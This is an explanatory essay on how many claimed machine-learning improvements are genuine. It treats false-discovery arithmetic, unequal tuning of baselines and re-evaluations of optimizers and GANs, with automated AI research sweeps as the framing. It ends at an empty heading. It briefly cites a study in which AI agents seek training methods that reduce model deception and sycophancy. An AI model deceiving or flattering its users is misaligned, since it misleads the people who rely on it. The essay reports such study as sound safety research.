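# How often proposed machine-learning improvements are real, and what this implies for automated safety experiments

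## What a genuine improvement is, and why its frequency matters

Machine-learning researchers make progress mostly by changing a model's design, its training or the software around it, then checking whether the changed system beats the unchanged one on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). The change is called an intervention, and the unchanged system is the baseline. Papers report many interventions that beat their baselines. Some of these gains are real, but others come from luck or from giving the new method more care than the baseline.

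AI agents now run these comparisons in bulk, in searches called automated sweeps. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 interventions and reports the winners, meaning those that beat the baseline. Anyone who plans to use the winners wants to know how many are real improvements. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten safety failures, such as deception and sycophancy. They warn that their best method's score probably overstates how well the method works, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

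Scores are noisy because they depend on more than the intervention. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the model. Tuning is the search for the hyperparameters that give a method its best score, so a method that gets 200 tuning trials has an advantage over one that gets five. Changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples, also changes the score. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an automated research system that first measures this seed noise, then attributes gains to its agent's edits only when they clearly exceed it.

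*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured the noise in scores by re-randomizing one ingredient of training at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks. The total spread in scores was of the same order as the individual improvements that published papers had claimed. The choice of which data to train and test on had the largest effect. Repeating the tuning procedure changed scores about as much as changing the starting weights, although researchers who repeat their runs usually vary only the starting weights.

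A measured gain is an estimate of the true effect, which is the expected score with the intervention minus the expected score without it, averaged over all seeds, after both sides have had fair tuning.

### Improvement, null and harm

Suppose the smallest effect worth caring about is one point on some benchmark. An intervention is a genuine improvement if its true effect is a gain of more than one point, and harmful if its true effect is a loss of more than one point. Anything in between is a true null, including a change that really adds a tenth of a point.

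The null category includes a band around zero because, outside of simple counts, an effect is very rarely exactly zero, as *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a paper on testing for absent effects, points out. If only an exact zero counted as a null, the category would be almost empty and therefore useless.

People often use "it didn't work" to cover both nulls and harm. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also combines them in its formal definition for self-improving agents, which counts an accepted change as false if its true gain is at or below a chosen threshold, whether it did nothing or made things worse. This definition is sensible for deciding which changes to keep, but it doesn't help in working out how many of the interventions tried were nulls.

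Another mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as "no effect". A weak test misses many real improvements, and their results look just like those of nulls. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends running two tests, one of whether the effect lies below the upper edge of the band and one of whether it lies above the lower edge. An intervention should be called null only if it passes both.

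Microsoft tested new website features by randomly showing some visitors the new feature and others the old page. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reported that about a third of ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve, a third produced no significant change and a third hurt it. The team behind each idea had expected it to help. Some of the ideas that produced no significant change may have been improvements too small for the experiments to detect.

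How wide the band should be depends on the stakes. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) note in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that for a search engine with revenue in the billions, a loss of half a percent costs tens of millions of dollars. The band there has to be very narrow. But narrower bands require more data. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users, or four times as many training runs with different seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues instead call a difference meaningful if the new method would beat the old one in at least 75% of paired runs.

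How a method is classified also depends on what it is compared with. Say an untrained model scores 40 on a safety benchmark, a default training recipe brings it to 60, and the best existing method, properly tuned, reaches 70. A new method that scores 65 beats the untrained model by 25 points and the default recipe by 5, but falls 5 points short of the best existing method. Chen and colleagues compare against the untrained model. On their scale, 0 means no change from that model, 1 means a perfect score, and a negative number means a regression. This is a fair test of whether a failure can be reduced at all, but it is a low bar, since older methods may also beat the untrained model.

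Fewer proposed changes are genuine improvements when the baseline is stronger. In the 2020 paper, about two thirds of ideas at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft failed to improve their target metric, but in well-optimized products such as search engines 80–90% failed. These figures come from websites, but the pattern probably holds for language models too, because people find the easy gains first in any field.

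### How many of the winners are real

The base rate is the share of interventions tried that are genuine improvements. Power is the probability that a genuine improvement of a given size passes the test. The false positive rate is the probability that an intervention with no effect passes it. For simplicity, we assume that harmful interventions never pass.

Winners then come from two places. Genuine improvements contribute the base rate times the power. Nulls contribute their own share of the sweep times the false positive rate. Dividing the first by the total gives

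genuine share of winners = (base rate × power) / (base rate × power + null share × false positive rate)

Suppose 100 of the agent's 1,000 interventions are genuine improvements and 900 are true nulls, and the test has 80% power and the usual 5% false positive rate. Then 80 of the improvements and 45 of the nulls pass, so the agent reports 125 winners, of which 45, or 36%, are false. The 5% rate is the share of nulls that pass, so it doesn't imply that 95% of winners are real.

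With 30% power, only 30 of the 100 genuine improvements pass, while 45 of the 900 ineffective interventions still do, so 60% of the winners are false. If half the interventions are genuine and power is 80%, 400 winners are real and 25 are false, a false share of about 6%. If only 1% are genuine, at the same power, the false share is 86%. *P-values* (2016) works through this last case with the same formula.

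| Base rate | Power | False positive rate | Real winners | False winners | Share of winners that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 5% | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 8 | about 50 | 86% |

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), an essay on medical research, is the best-known source of this argument, though it credits the basic result to earlier work. It starts from the odds *R*, the ratio of true relationships to absent ones among all those tested. With ten genuine improvements for every ninety nulls, *R* is one ninth. A finding is more likely true than false only if power times *R* exceeds the false positive rate. In the 1,000-intervention example, that requires power above 45%, so a positive result from the sweep with 30% power is more likely false than true.

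Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a version simple enough to work out mentally. The odds that an improvement is genuine after a positive test equal the odds before the test multiplied by power divided by the false positive rate. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the multiplier is 16, so odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, or a 64% chance that the improvement is genuine. Even perfect power would raise the multiplier only to 20, so a sweep of mostly bad ideas needs a stricter threshold, not just more power.

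Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, gives a medical version of the example, with 1,000 tests of candidate drugs, 10% of which work. He also simulated 100,000 tests with a real effect and 100,000 without one, and got the same false discovery rate of 36%. His simulations also showed something the formula doesn't, which is that the effects that pass a test tend to be overestimated. With power of about 46%, the real effects that passed appeared 1.4 times their true size on average, and with power of 22% they appeared 1.8 times their true size. If a sweep's winners are ranked by measured gain, the gains at the top of the list will probably shrink on a rerun.

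### Realistic values for power and false positives

The 80% power and 5% false-positive rate are textbook figures, and ordinary machine-learning practice does much worse. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated the common habit of training each method once and declaring a winner if the gap is as large as a typical published improvement. That rule gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements, for a power of about 25%. In the 1,000-intervention example, it would pick 25 real winners and 90 false ones, so nearly four in five winners would be false. Their recommended test, based on how often one method beats the other across paired runs, had about 5% false positives and 70% power, which would reduce the false share in the example to 39%.

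Low statistical power was already a known problem in language processing. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) compared the gains papers had claimed with the smallest gains that the standard test sets could reliably detect. It concluded that most future experiments on three of the datasets would lack adequate power to show an improvement over the best existing system.

The nominal 5% error rate can also be misleading. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, compared a method with itself. They trained the same network 100,000 times on each of seven text-labeling tasks, changing only the seed, and split the models into two groups, which they treated as rival methods. A standard significance test at the 5% level found a difference between single runs in 11–34% of cases, depending on the task. Comparing the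 best of 50 runs from each group, as a careful team might, still gave a difference in 9–29% of cases. The test is sound for checking whether one trained model would beat another on more text of the same kind, but people read it as showing that one method beats another.

Those differences run in both directions, so roughly half would favor whichever side was called new. The false positive rate for "the new method is better" is therefore about 5–17%. At 17%, with 80% power and a 10% base rate of real improvements, two thirds of the apparent improvements would be false.

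An agent that keeps any change with a higher score does far worse, because a change with no effect scores higher about half the time. If 900 changes have no effect, the agent keeps about 450 of them, alongside at most 100 real improvements. *PACE* (2026) tested this greedy rule on small self-modifying agents whose scores varied from run to run. Each search accepted between 13 and 21 changes on average, and 72–100% of them proved false when re-evaluated without sampling randomness.

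Retries do similar damage. Suppose an agent runs each intervention with five seeds and reports it if any of the five passes at the 5% level. An intervention with no effect now has a 23% chance of passing. Almost all the genuine improvements pass too, but so do about 204 false ones, which raises the false share of winners from 36% to 67%. Ioannidis made this calculation for several research teams working independently on the same question. He also modeled bias, the proportion of results that should have been negative but are reported as positive. If that proportion is 10%, the original sweep has 82 real winners and about 130 false ones. The fields he expected to suffer included those where methods are still experimental "and only “best” results are reported", and his example in 2005 was artificial intelligence.

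With enough seeds, a test of whether an effect is above zero will almost always pass an intervention whose true effect is a tenth of a point. If the smallest effect that counts is one point, that intervention is a null, and adding more seeds won't correct the error. Ioannidis warned about trivial effects in huge studies for this reason. Testing whether the gain exceeds the one-point threshold avoids the problem, and the definition that Sun and colleagues use allows for such a test.

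### Harmful changes and the unknown base rate

Assuming that harmful interventions never pass the test lowers the share of winners that are false. If 300 of the 900 failures in the example do harm and the test rejects them all, only the 600 with no effect can produce false winners. The number of false winners then drops from 45 to 30, and their share of all winners from 36% to 27%.

Single noisy runs, however, do let harmful changes through. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports on a training method whose success rate at one task ranged from 0 to 86% across five seeds. With that much noise, a real gain of 7.7 percentage points looks like a loss in 33–44% of single-run comparisons. By symmetry, a real loss of 7.7 points would look like a gain about as often. In the *PACE* experiments, the smallest agent became about five points less accurate on held-out questions after accepting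 a stream of supposed improvements, though larger agents lost less accuracy or none.

The base rate is the hardest number to estimate, and much of the argument over Ioannidis's essay has been about assumptions of this kind. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, called Colquhoun's 10% "wholly unrealistic", while admitting that they had no more idea of the true value than he did. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect but found the proof of "most" partly circular, because under the model even good studies can supply only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied, under the same title, that his estimates of the probability that a finding is true ranged from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the kind of study.

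The critics have a point about the headline, but their objections don't change the arithmetic, which is what matters for a sweep. The base rate should also be easier to measure in a sweep than in medicine as a whole. Colquhoun sees the base rate as a plain frequency, like the share of black balls in an urn, that enough careful testing could measure. Nobody can list every hypothesis tested in all of science, but an automated sweep logs every intervention it tries, so in principle somebody could draw a random sample, including interventions that seemed to fail, and retest them thoroughly. Without such a sample, any estimate of the share of interventions in a safety sweep that have no real effect rests partly on guesswork.

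False winners accumulate because later work builds on them. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a system of cooperating research agents, every agent starts from the same current best version. If that version is a false winner, it spoils the baseline for every later comparison, a problem the paper calls champion pollution. To guard against this, the system immediately accepts gains larger than twice the seed noise and requires smaller ones to be confirmed with a second seed.

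A second test filters out most false improvements if it is independent of the first. If the 125 winners are retested at the same power and threshold, 64 of the 80 real ones pass again, along with two or three of the 45 false ones. The false share falls from 36% to about 3%, but 16 real improvements are lost. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) argues more generally that even a little replication makes findings much more likely to be true.

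Rerunning a comparison with fresh random seeds only removes the effect of luck. If researchers tuned the new method thoroughly but left the baseline on its default settings, the baseline will lose every rerun too. Bouthillier and colleagues point to recommender systems, network pruning and metric learning as areas where fairer comparisons changed the conclusions.

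## Re-evaluations that tune every method equally

The inventor of a method usually spends weeks adjusting it, and each adjustment is in effect a tuning trial. The baseline rarely gets as much tuning. Its score may come from an older paper, from default settings, or from a run that uses the settings chosen for the new method. The new method can then score higher just because its inventor searched harder for good settings.

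Suppose two methods are identical, and their scores across plausible hyperparameter settings follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. The best of five random settings will score about 72.3 on average, and the best of 200 about 75.5. The method that gets 200 trials will therefore look 3.2 points better, on average, than the one that gets five. More generally, if F(x) is the share of settings that score below x, the chance that k random settings all score below x is F(x)^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. Five trials have a 5% chance of including one of the top 1% of settings, while 200 trials have an 87% chance.

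Rerunning an experiment with new seeds won't reveal that the baseline was tuned less than the new method. To learn what the new method adds, researchers have to tune both equally hard. They have done this in several areas of machine learning, and the old baselines have often improved more than the newer methods.

### Recurrent language models

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) is an early example. Language models predict the next word of a text, and at the time most were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The standard design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), from 1997. Two newer designs had better reported scores. These were the Recurrent Highway Network and a design that Zoph and Le had found by automated search, usually called NAS (neural architecture search).

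The usual score for such models is perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

Melis and colleagues gave each design the same number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same automatic tuner, Google's Vizier, which picks each new setting based on the scores of earlier trials. They tuned the learning rate, the weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at every step), the share of parameters in the word table, and several dropout rates. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network memorizes less. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

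The published scores below come from models with 24 to 28 million parameters, and the re-tuned models have 24 million. Penn Treebank is a small collection of news text. WikiText-2 is about twice as large and consists of Wikipedia articles.

| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, re-tuned | WikiText-2, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
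| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

On the published scores, the LSTM was 3.6 points worse than the Recurrent Highway Network and 5.0 points worse than NAS. After tuning, it beat them by 3.9 and 1.4 points, respectively. (An LSTM from 2014 had scored 78.4, but it lacked two features that all the later models had, so 69.0 is the fairer starting point.) Melis and colleagues also retrained their best models with new seeds. Chance variation was about 0.4 points on Penn Treebank, and they treated a gap of 1.0 as reliable, which is only a little smaller than the LSTM's lead over NAS.

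The newer designs gained less from tuning, probably because they had already been tuned more. Melis and colleagues suspect that the Recurrent Highway Network's inventors tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM, and they call such tuning nearly unavoidable when developing a model. Zoph and Le had already run a grid search for NAS.

Reusing settings tuned on another dataset can also worsen a model's score. Earlier papers tuned their models on Penn Treebank and reused those settings on WikiText-2. When Melis and colleagues did the same with a 24-million-parameter LSTM, it scored 76.3, worse than the 65.9 it scored when they tuned it on WikiText-2 itself. That 10.4-point difference is larger than any gap between the three re-tuned designs.

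Melis and colleagues couldn't rule out that their setup happened to favor LSTMs, and they tested the Recurrent Highway Network at a depth of five, though the published model had a depth of ten. They also describe the three designs as closely matched overall, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of almost ten points on WikiText-2. The Recurrent Highway Network did clearly worse than a well-tuned LSTM on both datasets, so it counts there as a harmful change rather than one with no effect.

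On a third dataset, enwik8, models predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time. The re-tuned LSTM and Recurrent Highway Network tied at 1.30 bits per character (lower is better). This was slightly behind the best published Recurrent Highway Network, at 1.27, probably because Melis and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long. A year later, in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018) trained an LSTM of about the same size for longer and reached 1.232, so even a careful re-evaluation had left this baseline too weak.

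Merity and colleagues also found a newer design useful. The quasi-recurrent network, which does more of its work in parallel, processed a batch of text about three times as fast as an LSTM. On a larger Wikipedia dataset, it lowered the best perplexity from 37.2 to 33.0, but on enwik8 it did worse than the LSTM and several older models.

Melis and colleagues give a reason such care had become necessary. When neural language models first replaced older kinds, the gains were large enough to see even with sloppy tuning. By 2017 researchers were comparing good neural designs with each other, and the differences were about as small as the errors in tuning. Similarly, in Kohavi and colleagues' website experiments, ideas failed more often on products that were already well optimized.

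### Image generators and the tuning budget

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce images by training two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Each network is trained to reduce its own loss function, and researchers proposed many new loss functions after the first GAN paper in 2014. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions, including the two from the original paper.

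They scored the images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, one feeds real and generated images through an image classifier called Inception, records the activity of one layer, and fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to each set of images. The FID is the distance between these two Gaussians:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the means for the real and generated images, Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariances, which describe how the images vary, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A perfect match gives 0, so lower is better. A generator that draws only one kind of image gets a poor FID because its images vary too little. A serious weakness of FID is that a generator that had merely memorized its training images would get an excellent score.

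Lucic and colleagues used the same network architecture for all seven versions, except for one that needed a different discriminator. For each version on each of four datasets, they tried 100 random hyperparameter settings, then reran the best setting with 50 seeds. This took the equivalent of almost seven years on a single graphics processor.

Lucic and colleagues used their 100 runs per version to estimate the best FID they would have got with a smaller budget. They drew k of the runs at random, kept the lowest FID, repeated this 5,000 times and averaged the results. The average best FID falls as k grows, as F(x)^k predicts. A worse GAN with a large budget could therefore beat a better one with a small budget, and at small budgets no comparison was statistically meaningful. If a paper reports only its lowest FID, readers can't separate the effect of the method from that of the computing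 time. Lucic and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of the best score at a stated budget.

They concluded that most versions reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beats the "non-saturating" GAN of 2014. Their results are slightly more favorable to the newer methods than this conclusion suggests. The table compares the 2014 GAN with the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) and with a variant, WGAN-GP, that adds a penalty to stabilize training. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation of the FID over the reruns.

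| Dataset | Non-saturating GAN | WGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 20.3 ± 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 24.5 ± 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 55.8 ± 0.9 |
| CelebA (faces) | 55.0 ± 3.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |

WGAN has the lower mean on all four datasets. The difference is negligible on MNIST but large on faces, where WGAN-GP does better still. With 50 reruns each, even the 3.3-point gap on CIFAR-10 is about eight times its standard error. But the reruns cover only seed noise, and a different random draw of 100 settings might have found a better configuration for either method. WGAN was also more sensitive when Lucic and colleagues reused a range of settings from one dataset on another, so someone with little time for tuning might still prefer the older GAN.

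The study used one modest architecture and small images, and Lucic and colleagues say that larger networks might reveal larger differences between methods. They also picked the checkpoint from each training run with the best FID against the test images. This makes every method look better than it should, but probably doesn't favor any one of them.

Earlier papers on GANs for text had reported only the single best run. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) gave each model 100 random tuning trials and retrained the best configuration seven times. None of the GANs convincingly beat an ordinary language model. When the search could also tune the amount of adversarial training, less was consistently better, which suggests that adversarial training made the text models worse.

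### Metric learning and tuning on the test set

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together and different images far apart. A shop can use it to find products that look like a customer's photo. The classic method, the contrastive loss of 2006, penalizes matching pairs of images that lie too far apart and non-matching pairs that lie too close together. By 2019 many papers were reporting that their new losses were more than twice as accurate as the contrastive loss.

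Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, retested two classic losses, contrastive and triplet, and twelve newer methods on three standard datasets (birds, cars and online products). All methods used the same network, batch size and image-cropping method. For each loss, an automatic tuner ran 50 rounds of cross-validation. Each round split the training categories into four parts and scored the model on each part in turn after training on the other three. Tuning did not use the test categories. Musgrave and colleagues then trained each method ten times with its best settings.

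Many earlier papers had claimed relative gains of more than 100% over the contrastive loss. In the retest, the best newer method was 4.6% better on cars and 4.2% better on products, in relative terms. On birds, no newer method beat the contrastive loss at all. (These figures are for how often the closest match is correct, using the combined output of four networks.)

With the one-point threshold from the earlier example, the twelve newer methods divide as follows.

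| Dataset | Contrastive loss | Better by more than 1 point | Within 1 point | Worse by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200) | 68.1% | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Cars (Cars196) | 81.8% | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Products (SOP) | 73.1% | 8 | 3 | 1 |

These are measured averages, so a method near the threshold could belong on the other side, but most margins are larger than the uncertainty. The share of claimed improvements that still beat the baseline ranges from zero to two thirds, depending on the dataset. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend as roughly flat. That is fair compared with what the papers had claimed, but three points on cars or products is still an improvement. On every dataset, most methods help or hurt by more than a point, so true nulls are a minority.

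The 100% gains came partly from researchers changing the network along with the loss. Metric-learning systems start from a network that has already learned to classify everyday images, and the choice of network matters. On the bird dataset, before any metric learning, the closest match was correct 41% of the time with GoogleNet, 49% with ResNet50 and 51% with BN-Inception. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and compared its results with those of methods that had used GoogleNet. Other papers used longer descriptions of each image, which also raises accuracy, or cropped images in a more elaborate way than they described. The code for a 2019 paper included a trick that raised accuracy on the bird dataset by two points, but the paper never mentions it.

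The baselines were also badly implemented. Many of the low scores for the contrastive loss seem to go back to a 2016 paper that compared only N/2 pairs of images in each batch of N. In a batch of 32, that is 16 of 496 possible pairs. Its version of the triplet loss used a margin of 1, when the best value is usually near 0.1. Later papers copied the low scores instead of rerunning the old methods.

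Most of the papers had also tuned on the test set. They divided each dataset into training and test categories and held out no validation data, so they measured test accuracy throughout training and reported the highest value. Test accuracy fluctuates by chance, so the highest of many measurements usually overstates how accurate the method is. Choosing hyperparameters by test score adds to the bias, because some settings happen to suit those particular test images. The new method gets dozens of chances at a lucky test score, while the baseline's score is copied from an earlier paper.

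Musgrave and colleagues didn't measure how much each of these flaws contributed. Their own comparison wasn't perfectly even either. They tuned the settings of each loss but trained the network at the same learning rate under every loss, and a different rate might have suited some losses better. Batch size also mattered, since a method called FastAP did poorly with batches of 32 but caught up with the others on bird images with batches of 256.

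Roth and colleagues examined many of the same flaws at about the same time, although they tuned with a smaller search around the original papers' values. A loss that adds little to metric learning can still be useful elsewhere. NT-Xent, one of the twelve, was about 1.5 points worse than the contrastive loss on bird images, but under the name InfoNCE it became a standard loss for training networks on unlabeled data.

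### Optimizers for language models

An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient, which indicates how the error would change if each weight changed, into an actual update of the weights. For years the default has been Adam or its variant AdamW. AdamW keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and updates the weight w by

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

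where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Researchers have proposed well over a hundred optimizers. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) tested fifteen popular ones on eight tasks, with tuning budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 runs, for a total of more than 50,000 runs. No optimizer was best on every task, and Adam remained competitive. Trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as tuning a single one. The tasks were small by current standards, and the study did not include the newer optimizers designed since then for large language models.

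*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) filled that gap by comparing ten optimizers with AdamW in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Papers had claimed that several of the ten train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

Many of those papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. That speedup is as large as the biggest ones claimed for most of the new optimizers.

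These comparisons are fragile because a small difference in a model's final error can look like a large difference in speed. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate the effect in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. A language model's loss L, its average error in predicting text, falls very slowly with computing power C, roughly as L ∝ C^(−0.05). A small percentage change in loss is therefore equivalent to a percentage change in compute 20 times as large (1/0.05). If poor tuning makes the baseline's loss 2% worse, a rival method that is no better will seem to save about 40% of the compute.

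#### How Wen and colleagues tuned

Wen and colleagues trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They measured the length of training in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and went from one to eight times that amount. Their tuning had three phases:

1. In six settings with smaller models, they tuned every hyperparameter of every optimizer, one at a time. They kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing helped.
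2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values shift with model size or training length, and re-tuned only those in six more settings.
3. They fitted a formula to the twelve sets of best values and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

To calculate a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of training data and used it to find how much data AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to reach the loss that the other optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

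The results fell well short of the claims. The fastest optimizers were all "matrix-based". Matrix-based methods such as Muon and Soap treat a layer's weights as one matrix and transform the update as a whole, while AdamW scales each weight's update separately.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Tuned comparison, up to 520 million parameters | Tuned comparison, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
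| Muon (matrix-based) | 2× | about 1.3×, at most 1.4× | about 1.1× |
| Soap (matrix-based) | 1.4× | about 1.3×, at most 1.4× | about 1.1× |
| Mars | 2× | below 1.2× on average | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | below 1.2× on average | not tested |
| Sophia | 2× | no significant speedup | not tested |

Soap's claim was the most accurate, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made an unusually low learning rate look best for AdamW. Equal tuning can therefore still give an unfair result if something else in the experiment makes the baseline perform worse.

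Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't work either. The best weight decay for an optimizer called Lion was about 0.6, against about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would handicap at least one. Comparing optimizers partway through training can also mislead, because their loss curves may cross as the learning rate falls toward the end.

At 1.2 billion parameters, even the remaining 1.1× speedup had little practical value. Across ten standard tests of language ability, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% and the Muon model 67.0%. Wen and colleagues also measured the speedup in tokens rather than hours. Each step of a matrix-based optimizer takes up to 10% longer in a good implementation, which could cancel most of a 1.1× gain. They predicted from their fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

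#### The disagreement with Semenov and colleagues

At almost the same time, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar comparison of 11 optimizers and got a different ranking. They trained about 2,900 models, the largest ordinary one with 720 million parameters. AdEMAMix and Mars did best at that size. Both refine AdamW without treating the weights as a matrix. Soap beat AdamW in shorter runs but fell behind it in the longest.

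Both teams tuned carefully, and they agree on several basics, such as the importance of weight decay and of lowering the learning rate far enough by the end of training. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. For their small models, Semenov and colleagues mostly used batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues never went below 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favor Mars and AdEMAMix because they smooth out noise.

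This explanation doesn't fit the results for Mars. Semenov and colleagues found that Mars did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. It came second in their 720-million-parameter runs, which used batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues didn't test AdEMAMix, so their results can't show whether its lead would survive.

Their other explanation, differences in tuning, is more convincing. In the 720-million-parameter runs, Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models and in some cases not re-tuned. Wen and colleagues found that the best rates at a similar size were usually 0.004 to 0.008. In Semenov and colleagues' own test of five learning rates on a small model, Soap and their version of Muon did best at the highest rate, 0.002. The best rate may have been higher still, in which case the comparison was unfair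 to the matrix-based optimizers.

Training length may matter for a similar reason. Semenov and colleagues generally tuned at about the Chinchilla length and reused those settings for longer runs, although they re-tuned for some long runs with small models. Wen and colleagues re-tuned at each length for all but their largest models, and found that Soap's advantage over AdamW grew with more data.

Semenov and colleagues also show how settings can decide which optimizer wins. Soap's inventors had reported that it beats AdamW, using defaults from a popular code library. Semenov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a model with 583 million parameters, but let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and dropped an extra term from the loss. AdamW then did better. Wen and colleagues, with their own tuning, still found Soap faster. Two well-resourced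 teams thus disagree about whether Soap beats AdamW in some conditions, probably because their settings differed.

#### Does the gain really shrink with size?

Undertuning can also hurt the new method, and Qiu and colleagues argue that it hurt matrix-based optimizers in larger models. Running thousands of trials on a large model is too expensive, so researchers tune a small one and use a rule to adjust the settings for the large one. Qiu and colleagues worked out how each optimizer's learning rate should change as a model gets wider and deeper, and found that weight decay should be inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and Shampoo, an older matrix-based optimizer, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the settings constant instead, the advantage quickly disappeared. Even with a rule that works well for AdamW,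 Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at the largest size.

They were also careful with the baseline. AdamW got its own scaling rule, and doubling or halving the larger models' learning rate or weight decay didn't improve results for any optimizer. Wen and colleagues did less to check the challengers at their largest size. At 1.2 billion parameters, they tested their formula with a full round of tuning only for AdamW. If the formula worked less well for Muon, the comparison would understate Muon's gain.

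*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang et al., 2026), a sequel by some of the same researchers, partly supports this view. Plain Muon was again only about 10% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. But the paper also tests a modification called Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. In ordinary training, weight decay affects how large the weights become, and the same update changes a large matrix proportionally less than a small one. The effective step size therefore depends on both the learning rate and the weight decay. With Hyperball, it no longer depends on weight decay, and the best learning rate shifts less as models grow. Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and its lead grew with longer training.

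The same team also trained models with 8 billion parameters, where Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. They chose the settings for both runs by hand, which is the weakness the original study criticized, so this result deserves less weight than those at 1.2 billion parameters.

These studies are strong evidence that matrix-based optimizers improve on AdamW in models of up to about a billion parameters. The size of the improvement near a billion parameters is less certain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 1.4 times. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. This shows that the method works at that scale, but measuring its improvement over AdamW fairly would require an equally large run with a well-tuned AdamW.

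### What counts as surviving

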